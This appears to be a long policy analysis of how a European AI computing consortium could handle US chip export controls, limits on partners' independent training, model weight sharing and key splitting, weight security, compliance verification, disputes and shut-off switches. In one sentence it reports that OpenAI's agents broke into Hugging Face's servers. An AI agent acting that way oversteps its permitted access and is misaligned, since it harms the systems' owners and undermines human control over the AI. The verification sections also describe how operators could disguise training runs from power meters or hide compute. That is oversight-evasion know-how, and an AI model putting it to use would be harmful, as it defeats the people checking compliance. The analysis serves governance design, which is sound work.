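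Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that exports to about 40 countries already required licences. The new rule adds five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), and Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. If Brazil or Singapore joined a consortium, the other members could not promise to place American chips there without American permission. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in those five countries without a licence if they report monthly, so an American cloud company in São Paulo would have easier access than a Brazilian national laboratory.

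The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and supported a bill in Congress that would have given it authority over such rentals. BIS now also says that its earlier rules have prohibited these services for Chinese companies since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules that position as retroactive. A European operator can hardly rely on a legal challenge, because it needs its next delivery of chips long before a court would decide.

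#### A European consortium with American processors

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rule does not ban American chips in allied data centres. EFAI's seven founders can therefore keep ordering from AMD and Nvidia, but the rule affects whom they may serve.

The robot maker Kuka has its headquarters in Augsburg, Germany, but belongs to the Chinese company Midea. If Kuka rented more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power at a European site, the site's suppliers would therefore need an American licence. The operator would also need permission for chips it had already installed, because the rule applies when the use of a data centre changes. If EFAI's sites pooled their workload, 400 H100s at one site and 400 at another would together exceed the limit.

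The rule's preamble also extends the licence requirement to customers that train advanced models for a Chinese company or provide such models to one. A start-up from EFAI's laboratory that used the pooled machines heavily and sold its model to a Chinese manufacturer could cause licensing problems for the whole laboratory. One partner's independent work could likewise put the joint programme's chip supply at risk.

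European equipment around the chips does not change this. The French company Bull will build LUMI-AI with its own interconnect and Nokia networking hardware, as Lilly reports, but AMD supplies the processors. Under a rule that BIS kept, a controlled chip stays subject to American export controls after a foreign company builds it into a server.

Partners that rent American cloud services are even more exposed to US decisions than those that own American chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommends promoting US-operated cloud services in countries that are not close allies, partly because the operator can revoke access. A chip owner that loses its licence may break American law by continuing to use its machines, but they still work, whereas a cloud customer loses the service. Independent work on an American cloud is therefore a poor fallback if the joint programme also uses American chips.

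#### The European chip plans of December 2026

At the Paris summit on 2 December, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She called for investment where dependence is most dangerous (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The summit's declaration includes plans for a European chip design company (reproduced in CursDeGuvernare, *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*).

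Its chips would go into cars, aircraft, robots, defence systems and industrial equipment, so they would compete little with the processors that EFAI needs for training. A carve-out for this company would therefore do almost no harm to the joint programme. Even with the company, EFAI would still depend on American suppliers. According to TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*, private investors are to fund a design centre due to produce its first designs by 2028, but the participants have not finalised the funding.

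Designing chips in Europe does not by itself remove the American veto. The French company SiPearl and the Spanish company Semidynamics want to build an AI system that could compete with Nvidia's for orders from the gigafactories. But etn.se's *Vill bygga europeiskt AI-rack* reports that TSMC makes SiPearl's Rhea1 processor in Taiwan. The United States claims authority over many of the chips made in factories such as TSMC's because those factories use American technology.

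The November rule requires a licence when a factory transfers certain advanced chips, whatever their destination, for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Designers headquartered in any of EFAI's seven founding states can qualify as authorised, but Israeli designers cannot. The American government can change the criteria, and a designer's status also depends on who owns it. If a Singaporean group bought a European design company, the company would generally need authorisation or individual approval.

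Chips for robots can also fall under the controls. The definition Mondaq quotes covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. A chip reaches that figure at 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and designers of self-driving cars want chips at least that fast.

In the Paris declaration, the leaders of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Finland, along with those of Sweden and Croatia, promised a coordinated approach to export controls towards major international partners. Italy, Luxembourg and Poland, the other founders of EFAI, did not sign it. EFAI's agreement should therefore contain its own duty to consult on export controls. A joint European response would have some force, because American chip companies depend on factories that use ASML's machines.

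### A worked clause for three partners

Suppose three fictional states form a consortium. Aldania makes AI chips, Brevia has a military AI programme, and Corland has neither. They pool 200,000 H100-equivalents, which can train a joint model of 10^27 FLOP in about five months. Their agreement could contain this article:

> **Independent work**
>
> 1. **Right.** Each partner may do any AI, computing or chip work outside the joint programme, within the limits of this article.
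> 2. **Who is covered.** A partner is responsible for its public bodies, for companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, and for anyone else who trains a model on its territory. It must pass any laws this requires.
> 3. **Contribution first.** A partner may keep any number of chips. If it falls more than 30 days behind with its contribution, it may not start an independent run above 10^25 FLOP until it has caught up.
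> 4. **Training limit.** A partner needs approval to train a model with more than one-fifth of the compute in the newest joint model. Until the first joint model is ready, the limit is 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
> 5. **What counts.** A model's training compute includes initial and later training, the compute in any earlier model that supplied weights, and the compute used to generate training data. If partners merge models, they add the totals.
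> 6. **Building on the joint model.** A partner may adapt the joint model, or train other models on its answers, using up to one-tenth of the joint model's training compute for all such work combined. The joint model's own compute does not count towards the limit in paragraph 4.
> 7. **Approval.** An independent technical panel decides within 30 days. If it does not, the request is approved. The panel may refuse only if it expects the new model to do better than the newest joint model on a fixed set of AI research tasks. It may also test any model that a partner builds mainly for AI research, and stop the work if that model does better than the newest joint model on these tasks.
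> 8. **Defence.** Brevia may train models with up to half of the newest joint model's compute, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP until the first one is ready, if it designs and uses them only for defence and intelligence. It must tell security-cleared members of the panel the size and dates of each run in advance. If anyone uses such a model for another purpose, paragraph 4 applies to all its training.
> 9. **Chips.** Aldania's companies may design, make and sell chips for anyone. Their contracts with the consortium must require them to deliver its orders within 26 weeks and not to move capacity reserved for those orders to other customers. If they train models on their own chips, paragraph 4 applies.
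> 10. **Existing projects.** Projects in the annex may continue up to the compute and end date listed there. A new generation of a model is a new project. A partner has 90 days after signature to finish any other run already under way.
> 11. **Foreign export controls.** A partner does not break this agreement if another state's export controls prevent a delivery. It must inform the others within five days and provide the same number of GPU-hours, on comparable chips, from machines it may lawfully use. A partner must obtain the other partners' consent before it accepts a customer or investor that could make the joint programme's chips require a foreign licence.
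> 12. **Changes and end.** The partners may tighten a limit only with the consent of every partner it affects. The limits end after four years unless all partners renew them. Paragraph 4 lapses if the joint laboratory releases no new model for 24 months.

Applying the article to particular cases before signature is a cheap way to find mistakes. These examples assume that the first joint model, of 10^27 FLOP, is ready:

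| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| A Corland university trains a model with 10^26 FLOP | Allowed, at half the limit |
| A Corland company stops a run at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, then adds 10^26 | Needs approval, because the total is 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Brevia's army declares a model of 4 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only for defence | Allowed under paragraph 8 |
| Brevia's tax office starts using the army's model | Breach, because the model exceeds the ordinary limit and has no approval |
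| An Aldanian chip company tests its chips by training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Needs approval |
| An Aldanian start-up distils the joint model with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Allowed under paragraph 6 |
| An American export rule stops Aldania from shipping chips to Corland | No breach, but Aldania provides GPU-hours on its own machines |
| A Chinese company wants to buy an Aldanian data centre operator that runs joint machines | Aldania needs the other partners' consent |

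Brevia gets the most freedom. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, its military can match a joint model about eight months after that model appears, compared with a year and a half for civilian developers under the ordinary limit. Corland would probably object, and could ask for the same exemption in case it ever starts a military programme, or for a larger access share in return. Aldania would accept the chip paragraph more readily than exclusivity, but might resist giving up its own GPU-hours because of an American decision. It could propose a yearly cap on those hours, which would leave Corland with the rest of the risk.

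## Holding model weights and sharing know-how

The article for Aldania, Brevia and Corland limits what each partner may build alone. How much a partner gains from the independent work it may still do depends largely on what it may take from the joint programme. A national laboratory that receives the joint weights can start from a finished model, and one that also receives the code and methods can build the next model more cheaply. A laboratory that receives none of these has only its own knowledge and whatever the consortium publishes.

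The joint weights are foreground knowledge, which the programme itself produces, as opposed to the background knowledge that partners bring in. The agreement can grant several rights in the weights separately:

| Right | What a partner may do | What it adds to independent work |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Run the model for its own ministries and researchers | Little beyond cheaper tools |
| Modify | Train the model further on its own data | A national version |
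| Retrain | Build a new model from the weights or from the model's answers | A large head start |
| Export | Sell access abroad or give the weights to a foreign customer | Income, in competition with the other partners |
| Military use | Adapt and run the model for its armed forces | A base model for defence work |

A partner with only the right to use the model would be in the same position as Britain, which uses the F-35 but never received its source code. But partners do not all need the same rights. Corland, which has no AI programme, mostly needs to run the model, while Brevia would give up a lot for the right to use it militarily.

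### ITER's rules on knowledge

ITER is a fusion reactor that China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in southern France. The members' 2006 agreement has an annex on intellectual property that a drafter can use as a model. Takano (2016), in *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*, describes the basic principle as the widest appropriate sharing of what the project produces. The main rules are:

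| Knowledge | Owner | Other members' rights in public fusion research | Other members' rights in commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground that a member produces | That member | Free, irrevocable licence | Licence on terms no worse than outsiders get |
| Foreground that the ITER Organization produces | The organisation | Free, irrevocable licence | Licence on terms no worse than outsiders get |
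| Background that a member builds into a part it supplies | The original owner | Free, irrevocable licence if the project needs the knowledge | The member must do its best to offer reasonable terms |
| Trade secrets in such a part | The original owner | The member must do its best to sell a licence or the part itself | The member must do its best to offer reasonable terms |

The ITER Organization can use the trade secrets free of charge to build, run and repair the reactor. A member's contractors often own the background, so the members have to pass these duties on to them. The model contract of Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for ITER, requires contractors to license background on fair terms to other firms working for the agency if those firms need it to use the foreground. An AI consortium would need similar terms with its chip and cloud suppliers.

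ITER's rules protect members' independent work well. They count anything a member develops outside the project as background intellectual property, even years after signing, so a national fusion programme keeps its own inventions. Members may use what they receive from ITER only for peaceful purposes, but this restriction does not apply to technology they develop independently.

The boundary would be harder to draw in AI. A researcher might think of a better training method while working on the joint model but first test it in a national laboratory, which would then claim it as background. ITER's members declare their inventions in a shared database, and their specialists have met every year since 2009 to discuss it. An AI consortium could go further and presume that a method is foreground if its inventor worked in the joint laboratory during the previous year, unless dated records prove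 otherwise.

ITER's treatment of trade secrets would also cause trouble, because much of an AI developer's most valuable background, such as its data mixtures and its record of failed experiments, is secret. If a consortium copied the annex unchanged, the joint laboratory could use a company's secret method, but the other partners would have to buy a licence to use it in their own work. ITER's limit to fusion would not suit AI either, because reactor designs have few other uses, while a licence for "AI research" would cover almost anything a national laboratory does.

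### Joint ownership, national versions and open release

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the international organisation owns its models and all other results of its work. Members receive a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips, but no copy of the weights. Transferring the intellectual property to a company and releasing the weights both count as major decisions. A Canadian laboratory could therefore do independent work below the treaty's compute limit, but it would have no right to build on the joint model.

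The company that trains the model would be better placed, because its engineers would learn every method they used. Under Forethought's draft, the training would be contracted out, perhaps to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The draft has no rule on background knowledge or on what the contractor may reuse. Without one, an American company could gain more from the project than most of the project's founders.

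Project Tapestry gives partners much more. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs the project and promises on its *Project Tapestry* page that partners will "fully own and control" the models they derive from the shared base. In return, participants share their improvements to the base (AI Alliance, 2026). The published terms include no test for distinguishing these improvements from a partner's own work. If Vietnamese engineers find a way to improve the model's reasoning while adapting it to Vietnamese law, both they and the project could claim the method. A workable technical test would treat everything a partner sends to the base as shared and everything it trains afterwards as its own.

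Partners' ownership of their versions will also be limited at first. According to the AI Alliance's technical site for *Project Tapestry*, the project plans to begin with an existing open-weights model and later move to a base model owned by the consortium. Until then, the original developer's licence determines what partners may do with their versions.

In September 2026 Tapestry reported its first results, from four sites in India, Australia and the United States that trained shared models by exchanging only weights. Halving the number of exchanges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. Sites that want a good model must therefore exchange weights often, so every participating site holds a recent copy. The project has a working group to study whether the exchanged weights reveal the private data used to train them.

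Open release gives everyone the weights, and EUROPA plans to release its model this way. National laboratories can build on such a model without negotiating, but so can their competitors, and the consortium can no longer reward partners for contributing more. The developer also loses control over how the model is used. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, who calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. The freedom to alter a model also helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work.

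Libnanews reports that EFAI's launch statement sets no licences, so the value of its founders' independent work is still unknown. If EFAI publishes its weights, the German laboratories in SPRIND's competition will get them at the same time as everyone else. If it restricts them to members, the founders will have to decide whether a private company that Germany funds may use Germany's rights.

### Splitting the key among nine founders

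A consortium that keeps its weights secret must decide who can unlock them. Forethought suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, to require the consent of two-thirds of the consortium's nine founders, or six. The method uses the fact that two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a curve of the fifth degree.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 4x, and gives each person one of its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two people can draw the line through their points and read off 7 at x = 0. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can have any value at x = 0.

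For nine founders and a threshold of six, the steps are:

1. A computer encrypts the weights with a random key K.
2. It chooses five random numbers and forms the curve f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a share gives no hint of the key's size.
3. Founder 1 receives f(1), founder 2 receives f(2), and so on up to f(9). The computer then deletes K and the five random numbers.
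4. To unlock the weights, any six founders combine their values, reconstruct the curve and calculate f(0), which is K.

The founders should split the key instead of the weights, because each share is as large as the secret. Nine shares of a model with 400 billion weights would take up 7.2 terabytes, while a typical key is only 32 bytes long. They also need a procedure in which no single computer ever holds the whole key, because whoever ran such a computer could keep a copy.

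Unlocking the model takes six of the nine founders, so any four can block it by refusing. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 do not include the United States. Six allies could therefore use the model against American wishes, provided they had a copy of the encrypted file and enough chips. Power would be distributed very differently under Forethought's voting scheme, which would give the United States 52% of the votes. The United States would probably demand a veto in the form of a second key that only it holds, so that unlocking required the United States and, for example, five of the other eight founders.

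Four founders could also block a lawfully approved deployment by withholding their shares of the key, so the treaty should oblige founders to supply their shares after a valid decision. If four founders destroyed their shares, nobody could open the file again.

### Protecting weights while a model runs

Splitting the key protects only stored weights. A chip normally needs the unencrypted numbers to produce an answer, so the computer decrypts the weights and loads them into memory. During training, they stay there for weeks or months. Whoever controls the machine while they are in memory may be able to copy them. Computers can calculate directly with encrypted numbers, but this takes many times more computing power.

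The split key alone could therefore not stop the United States from taking over a model running on American territory. It would work better with Forethought's shut-off switches. Another founder could switch off the machines, erasing their working memory, and the United States would then need five other founders to restart the model. Forethought thinks the United States might reject shared switches and mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

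Confidential computing narrows the gap by having the processor decrypt the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor also produces a signed report of the software it is running, which each founder can check before sending its share of the key. The protected area then assembles the key without showing it to anyone. The American research organisation RAND (2024) recommended the technique for model weights but found that developers had not widely adopted it.

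A host state can still attack hardware in its own buildings. In 2025 American university researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from protected areas, which let them make an unprotected machine look protected. The founders also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually American. And they have to inspect the approved software, because a faulty or malicious program could leak the weights.

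Limiting outgoing data helps protect model weights against remote theft. If a research site can send out only one gigabyte a day, enough for well over 100 million words, an attacker needs more than two years to extract an uncompressed model of 800 gigabytes. The regular backup to a second country would need a separate line that carries only encrypted files. Tapestry's sites cannot use such a limit because they exchange whole sets of weights.

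### How well developers protect weights now

RAND's framework has five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that developers at this level can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had conceded this in its August risk report and added that no leading developer had reached the required level.

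A new consortium should not expect to do better immediately. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, says that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. These measures slow research, which is a serious problem for a laboratory already behind the leaders. EFAI could reasonably accept weaker protection for models it plans to publish anyway and spend its security budget on the few it will withhold.

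American officials also warned on 2 December that undisclosed AI discoveries threaten some existing encryption, and that foreign services may be storing encrypted data to read later. Shamir's method is safe from this because it doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem. The founders would still need up-to-date encryption for the file and for the lines that carry the shares. Even if a thief eventually decrypted a stolen model, a delay of five years would limit the harm because the model would be very old by then.

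### Staff who take know-how home

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework from weights to training methods. They find that methods are harder to protect than weights because methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee can reveal a method at a conference by accident, for example. The report lists 44 ways methods can leak, and the experts consulted considered those involving people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

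Such knowledge can substitute for a great deal of computing power. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a laboratory that acquires two years of unpublished methods can do nine times as much with the same chips. A partner with 20,000 H100s could then train as if it had 180,000. This is an upper limit, since a returning researcher knows only part of the work and other laboratories discover many of the same methods.

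Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what the job requires. At the highest levels, employers also restrict staff travel and communication. These limits conflict with a common reason for joining a consortium, which is to train national experts. Partners that lend staff to the joint laboratory for a fixed period expect them to come back knowing more. The agreement should therefore specify what these staff may learn. For example, they could have full access to data preparation, testing and safety research, while a smaller permanent team handled the complete training method. Every partner should have at least one person on that team, or it will be unable to judge how the laboratory spends its money.

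ITER owns anything its employed or seconded staff invent there. An employer cannot take back what people remember, but it can pay them to wait before they join a competing project, within the limits of national law. German law, for example, allows such a restriction for at most two years and requires the employer to pay at least half of the person's former salary. During a six-month wait, the best methods would become about 1.7 times as efficient, at the rate assumed above. Longer waits would deter good applicants, and a ban on returning home would defeat the purpose of secondment.

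Publication needs a similar rule. ITER publishes scientific results after a reasonable delay, which gives inventors time to apply for patents. An AI laboratory could publish each result after six months unless a small security panel decided within that time to withhold it. The panel should review each withheld result every year, because a method that others have since discovered is no longer worth hiding.

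### Whether more partners mean more leaks

Critics of joint projects object that each additional partner adds staff, contractors and buildings from which secrets can leak, as happened when Khan stole secrets from Urenco's Dutch subcontractor. The risk does rise with each partner that holds a usable copy of the weights. If each of seven sites has a 5% chance of losing the weights each year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is about 30%. To bring that back to 5%, each site would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.7%. RAND therefore advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

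Supporters reply that a consortium can concentrate security in one well-protected place. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that developers may be unable to stop theft by determined states without government help. A consortium's member governments can vet staff and share intelligence about attackers. Forethought thinks an international project would be harder to secure than a purely American government project, but might be easier to secure than private companies.

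The reply is persuasive only if partners give up their separate copies. But a state that joined because it feared another Fable 5 cut-off will want the weights on its own territory. A consortium could partly meet both aims by storing an encrypted copy in every partner state and splitting the key among the partners, who would promise to supply their shares if the joint service failed for more than a set number of days. Each state would then have a fallback, and a thief who copied one state's file would still need the key. But each state would depend on several others to keep that promise, and the states most afraid of being cut off may insist on a copy they can open alone.

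## Checking compliance, settling disputes and leaving

A promise to keep a national model below a training limit is worth more if the other partners can check it. They can count chips, meter electricity and compare records, but each method has gaps, and several exist only as prototypes.

### How strict the checks need to be

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the strictest rules for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Their treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval above 10^22. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must stand in a declared, monitored site. At half their peak speed for 16-bit numbers,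 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the ban:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

With 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, they would need two years, the figure that Scher and colleagues use.

A consortium with a higher training limit than MIRI's can leave much larger sites unmonitored. Aldania, Brevia and Corland, the three fictional partners, cap independent training at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, 200 times MIRI's ceiling. A site with 3,200 H100s would need four years to reach that cap, so it could go unmonitored. This makes checking much easier, because small sites are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Partners would still have to count connected sites as one.

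### What each check can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that disappear or change owner | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Partners could start one now; no international register exists |
| Declared data centres, compared with satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and the work inside | Satellites are available; no AI treaty requires declarations |
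| Power meter | Training at a site that declared other work | The exact amount of computation | Simulations and tests on single chips |
| Network records | Undeclared data that enter or leave | Work that stays inside the site | Research designs |
| Workload logs, with some jobs run again | False entries | Jobs missing from the log | Operators keep logs; independent re-running is still research |
| Inspections | Hidden chips and altered equipment | Activity between visits | Routine at nuclear sites, not at AI data centres |
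| Reports from the chips themselves | Location and, in future, type of work | Chips whose owner has tampered with them | Location software exists; secure workload reports do not |

#### Registers and location checks

MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to register the location, type, number and serial numbers of their chips. They must then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Belfield would also begin with a registry and add random audits later. A consortium can copy these rules easily, because its members already have to count chips to value their contributions.

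Chips can also help confirm their location. A server at a known location sends a signal, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. Someone with physical access might extract the key and use it elsewhere, so Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. This method identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

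Nvidia has built optional software for tracking the location of its chips, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia will now require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would make such checks compulsory. A House committee passed it in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but it was still not law by 1 December. An amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to write the final rule.

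#### Power meters

During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so a site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates using a meter outside the operator's control to detect this rhythm. The simulated meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

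An operator can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. These figures are encouraging, but nobody has yet confirmed them at a real data centre, and the meter also flags other work with a similar rhythm.

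A consortium that permits training up to a limit also has to know how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that total power use reveals little about the amount, because the energy needed per operation varies. One schedule hid work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case, a faster number format could let the hidden work exceed that capacity. Under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting inspectors re-run declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

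Suppose a partner has 20,000 H100s and these percentages also apply to them. At full speed, they could perform 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. Hiding 41% of that would allow a secret run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the three partners' limit. Hiding 5.9% would allow 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the limit. The right to re-run work is therefore more useful to a consortium than a better meter.

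Sensors closer to the chip give more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests a probe on the power cable of a single processor, and Kimpson and colleagues cite 97% accuracy for a probe of this kind. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar hardware on a newer chip to look for training hidden among declared work. A large site would need thousands of these probes, or probes on a random sample of its processors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the processors' own counters at no extra cost. But the operator controls the counters, and Kimpson and colleagues report that the accuracy of such counters falls from 98% to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguised workloads.

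#### Network records and logs

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device gives the inspector a hash of each piece of traffic, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator stores the data, and the inspector can later request particular records and check them against their hashes, so the inspector sees only a sample of the content. Both sides have to trust the device, and it cannot detect a training run whose data are already inside the data centre.

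Logs are useful if inspectors can run some of the jobs again. If an operator has falsified 1% of the entries and inspectors re-run 300 randomly chosen jobs, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. They also need to look for jobs that the operator left out of the logs. Belfield mentions a proposal to send timed puzzles to random chips, because a chip that answers late may be busy with unreported work.

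#### Inspections and staff

Under MIRI's draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection, and each state can face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the whole Executive Council must consent to every inspection, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. A consortium should exclude the inspected partner from the vote.

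*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines technical checks with interviews and whistleblower programmes. The interviews and whistleblower programmes should work particularly well in a consortium, because staff from different countries share a laboratory and know what their former colleagues are building. The agreement should protect anyone who reports a breach against dismissal or prosecution at home.

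Chips that securely report their own work would replace many of these checks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since then.

### Why a military exemption is hardest to verify

Brevia may train larger models for its armed forces if it uses them only for defence. Inspectors can check the size of these training runs, but they have no tool for telling an army officer's questions to a model from a tax official's. Brevia also decides which sites are military, and it has good reasons to keep foreigners out of them.

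MIRI's draft lets sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues concede that this could weaken the treaty if other states consider it unfair. Some methods also fail at such sites. A computer with no outside connection cannot answer a location signal, so the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits instead.

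Chemical weapons inspectors already use a compromise called managed access. The inspected state may cover equipment, switch off screens and let inspectors enter only rooms they pick at random, but it must show in some other way that it is complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version for data centres. While the operator runs its usual, permitted work, inspectors briefly see the code and record the chips' power use and network activity. If later readings differ from this baseline, the inspectors have a reason to return.

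With managed access, Brevia's partners could count the chips at an army data centre, confirm that a declared run was roughly its declared size, and check that no cable connects the site to civilian ministries. They could not learn what the model is for without seeing secrets. They also could not stop someone from carrying the weights out, since an 800-gigabyte model fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A military exemption needs a firm cap on size because size is the part of the promise that outsiders can check.

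### A procedure for disputes

Most disputes will concern facts that change within days, while an international arbitration can easily take more than a year. A consortium could use these steps:

1. **Consultation.** A partner that suspects a breach writes to the other, which acknowledges the letter within 36 hours and explains itself within five days. Scher and colleagues use these deadlines, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation.
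2. **Expert finding.** If the explanation does not settle the matter, an independent technical panel establishes the facts within 14 days. It can order a temporary remedy.
3. **Arbitration.** Three arbitrators from outside the disputing states decide within 60 days whether the facts amount to a breach and what the partner owes. EU members would have to take questions of EU law to the Court of Justice instead.
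4. **Suspension.** If the partner does not comply, it loses its access share, new versions of the model and its vote on computing time until it does.

MIRI's draft treaty is much harsher. Its council can require a state to give up AI hardware, and it permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. Those powers reflect a belief that a single breach could kill everyone, and partners in an ordinary development project do not need them.

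#### Brevia's emergency

Suppose Brevia hosts 50,000 of the consortium's 200,000 processors. It reserves 40,000 of them to respond to a cyberattack, which it treats as a national emergency, and declares that it will use an existing AI model to search government software for weaknesses. The agreement requires a host to use its own processors first in an emergency, but Brevia's national laboratory continues to train a rival to the joint model on 20,000 processors of its own.

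Corland complains. Brevia replies that the details are secret and that the laboratory's machines are unsuitable. Security-cleared members of the panel then examine the site. The power meter shows a pattern of power use consistent with training, although Brevia declared that it was only running a finished model. The panel re-runs a sample of the logged jobs and finds that 10,000 processors worked on the emergency and 30,000 trained the national model.

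By the time the panel orders Brevia to return the processors, 21 days after it took them, the joint programme has lost about 20 million GPU-hours, worth €40 million at €2 per GPU-hour. The processors added about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the national model's training, a tenth of what the agreement permits, and the model is still within the limit. The panel therefore cannot order the laboratory to stop and can only punish the misuse of the emergency rule.

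The arbitrators could take 40 million hours from Brevia's future access share. If they took only 20 million, Brevia would in effect have borrowed the hours without penalty. If the partners expect to catch only half of such cases, they have to take back at least double the hours involved, or partners will gain on average by cheating.

Brevia could still refuse to return the processors, which are in its own building. The partners should therefore ask every host for a cash deposit at the start, perhaps €80 million in this case, and keep it with a bank outside the host state.

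### Shut-off switches held by every founder

Forethought proposes giving shut-off switches to the leaders of all nine founding states. These would be a stronger remedy against a host that takes over the machines.

However, each additional switch makes a wrongful shutdown more likely. If each founder's switch has a 2% chance a year of being used by accident, by hackers or for blackmail, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is about 17% a year. If a shutdown required any two founders to act together, the chance would fall to about 1%. A switch that one founder could use alone would also undermine the division of votes. New Zealand could stop a project in which the United States held 52% of the votes, and might threaten to do so in an argument over money.

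The damage depends on what the switch does. Pausing 200,000 processors loses only 4.8 million GPU-hours a day, worth €9.6 million at €2 each. Destroying them would cost about $6 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The milder version that Forethought mentions, in which founders can destroy only their own processors, would be a weak deterrent. If ownership followed the founders' planned investment, the eight smaller founders would own 22% of the processors, and destroying that share would leave the United States with most of its computing power.

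A host could also cut the line that carries the shut-off signal. To guard against this, designers can make the machines stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. Scher and colleagues suggest chips that need such permission from several states. The machines would otherwise stop whenever the connection failed, so they would need a grace period of a few days. A host could use that time to copy the weights.

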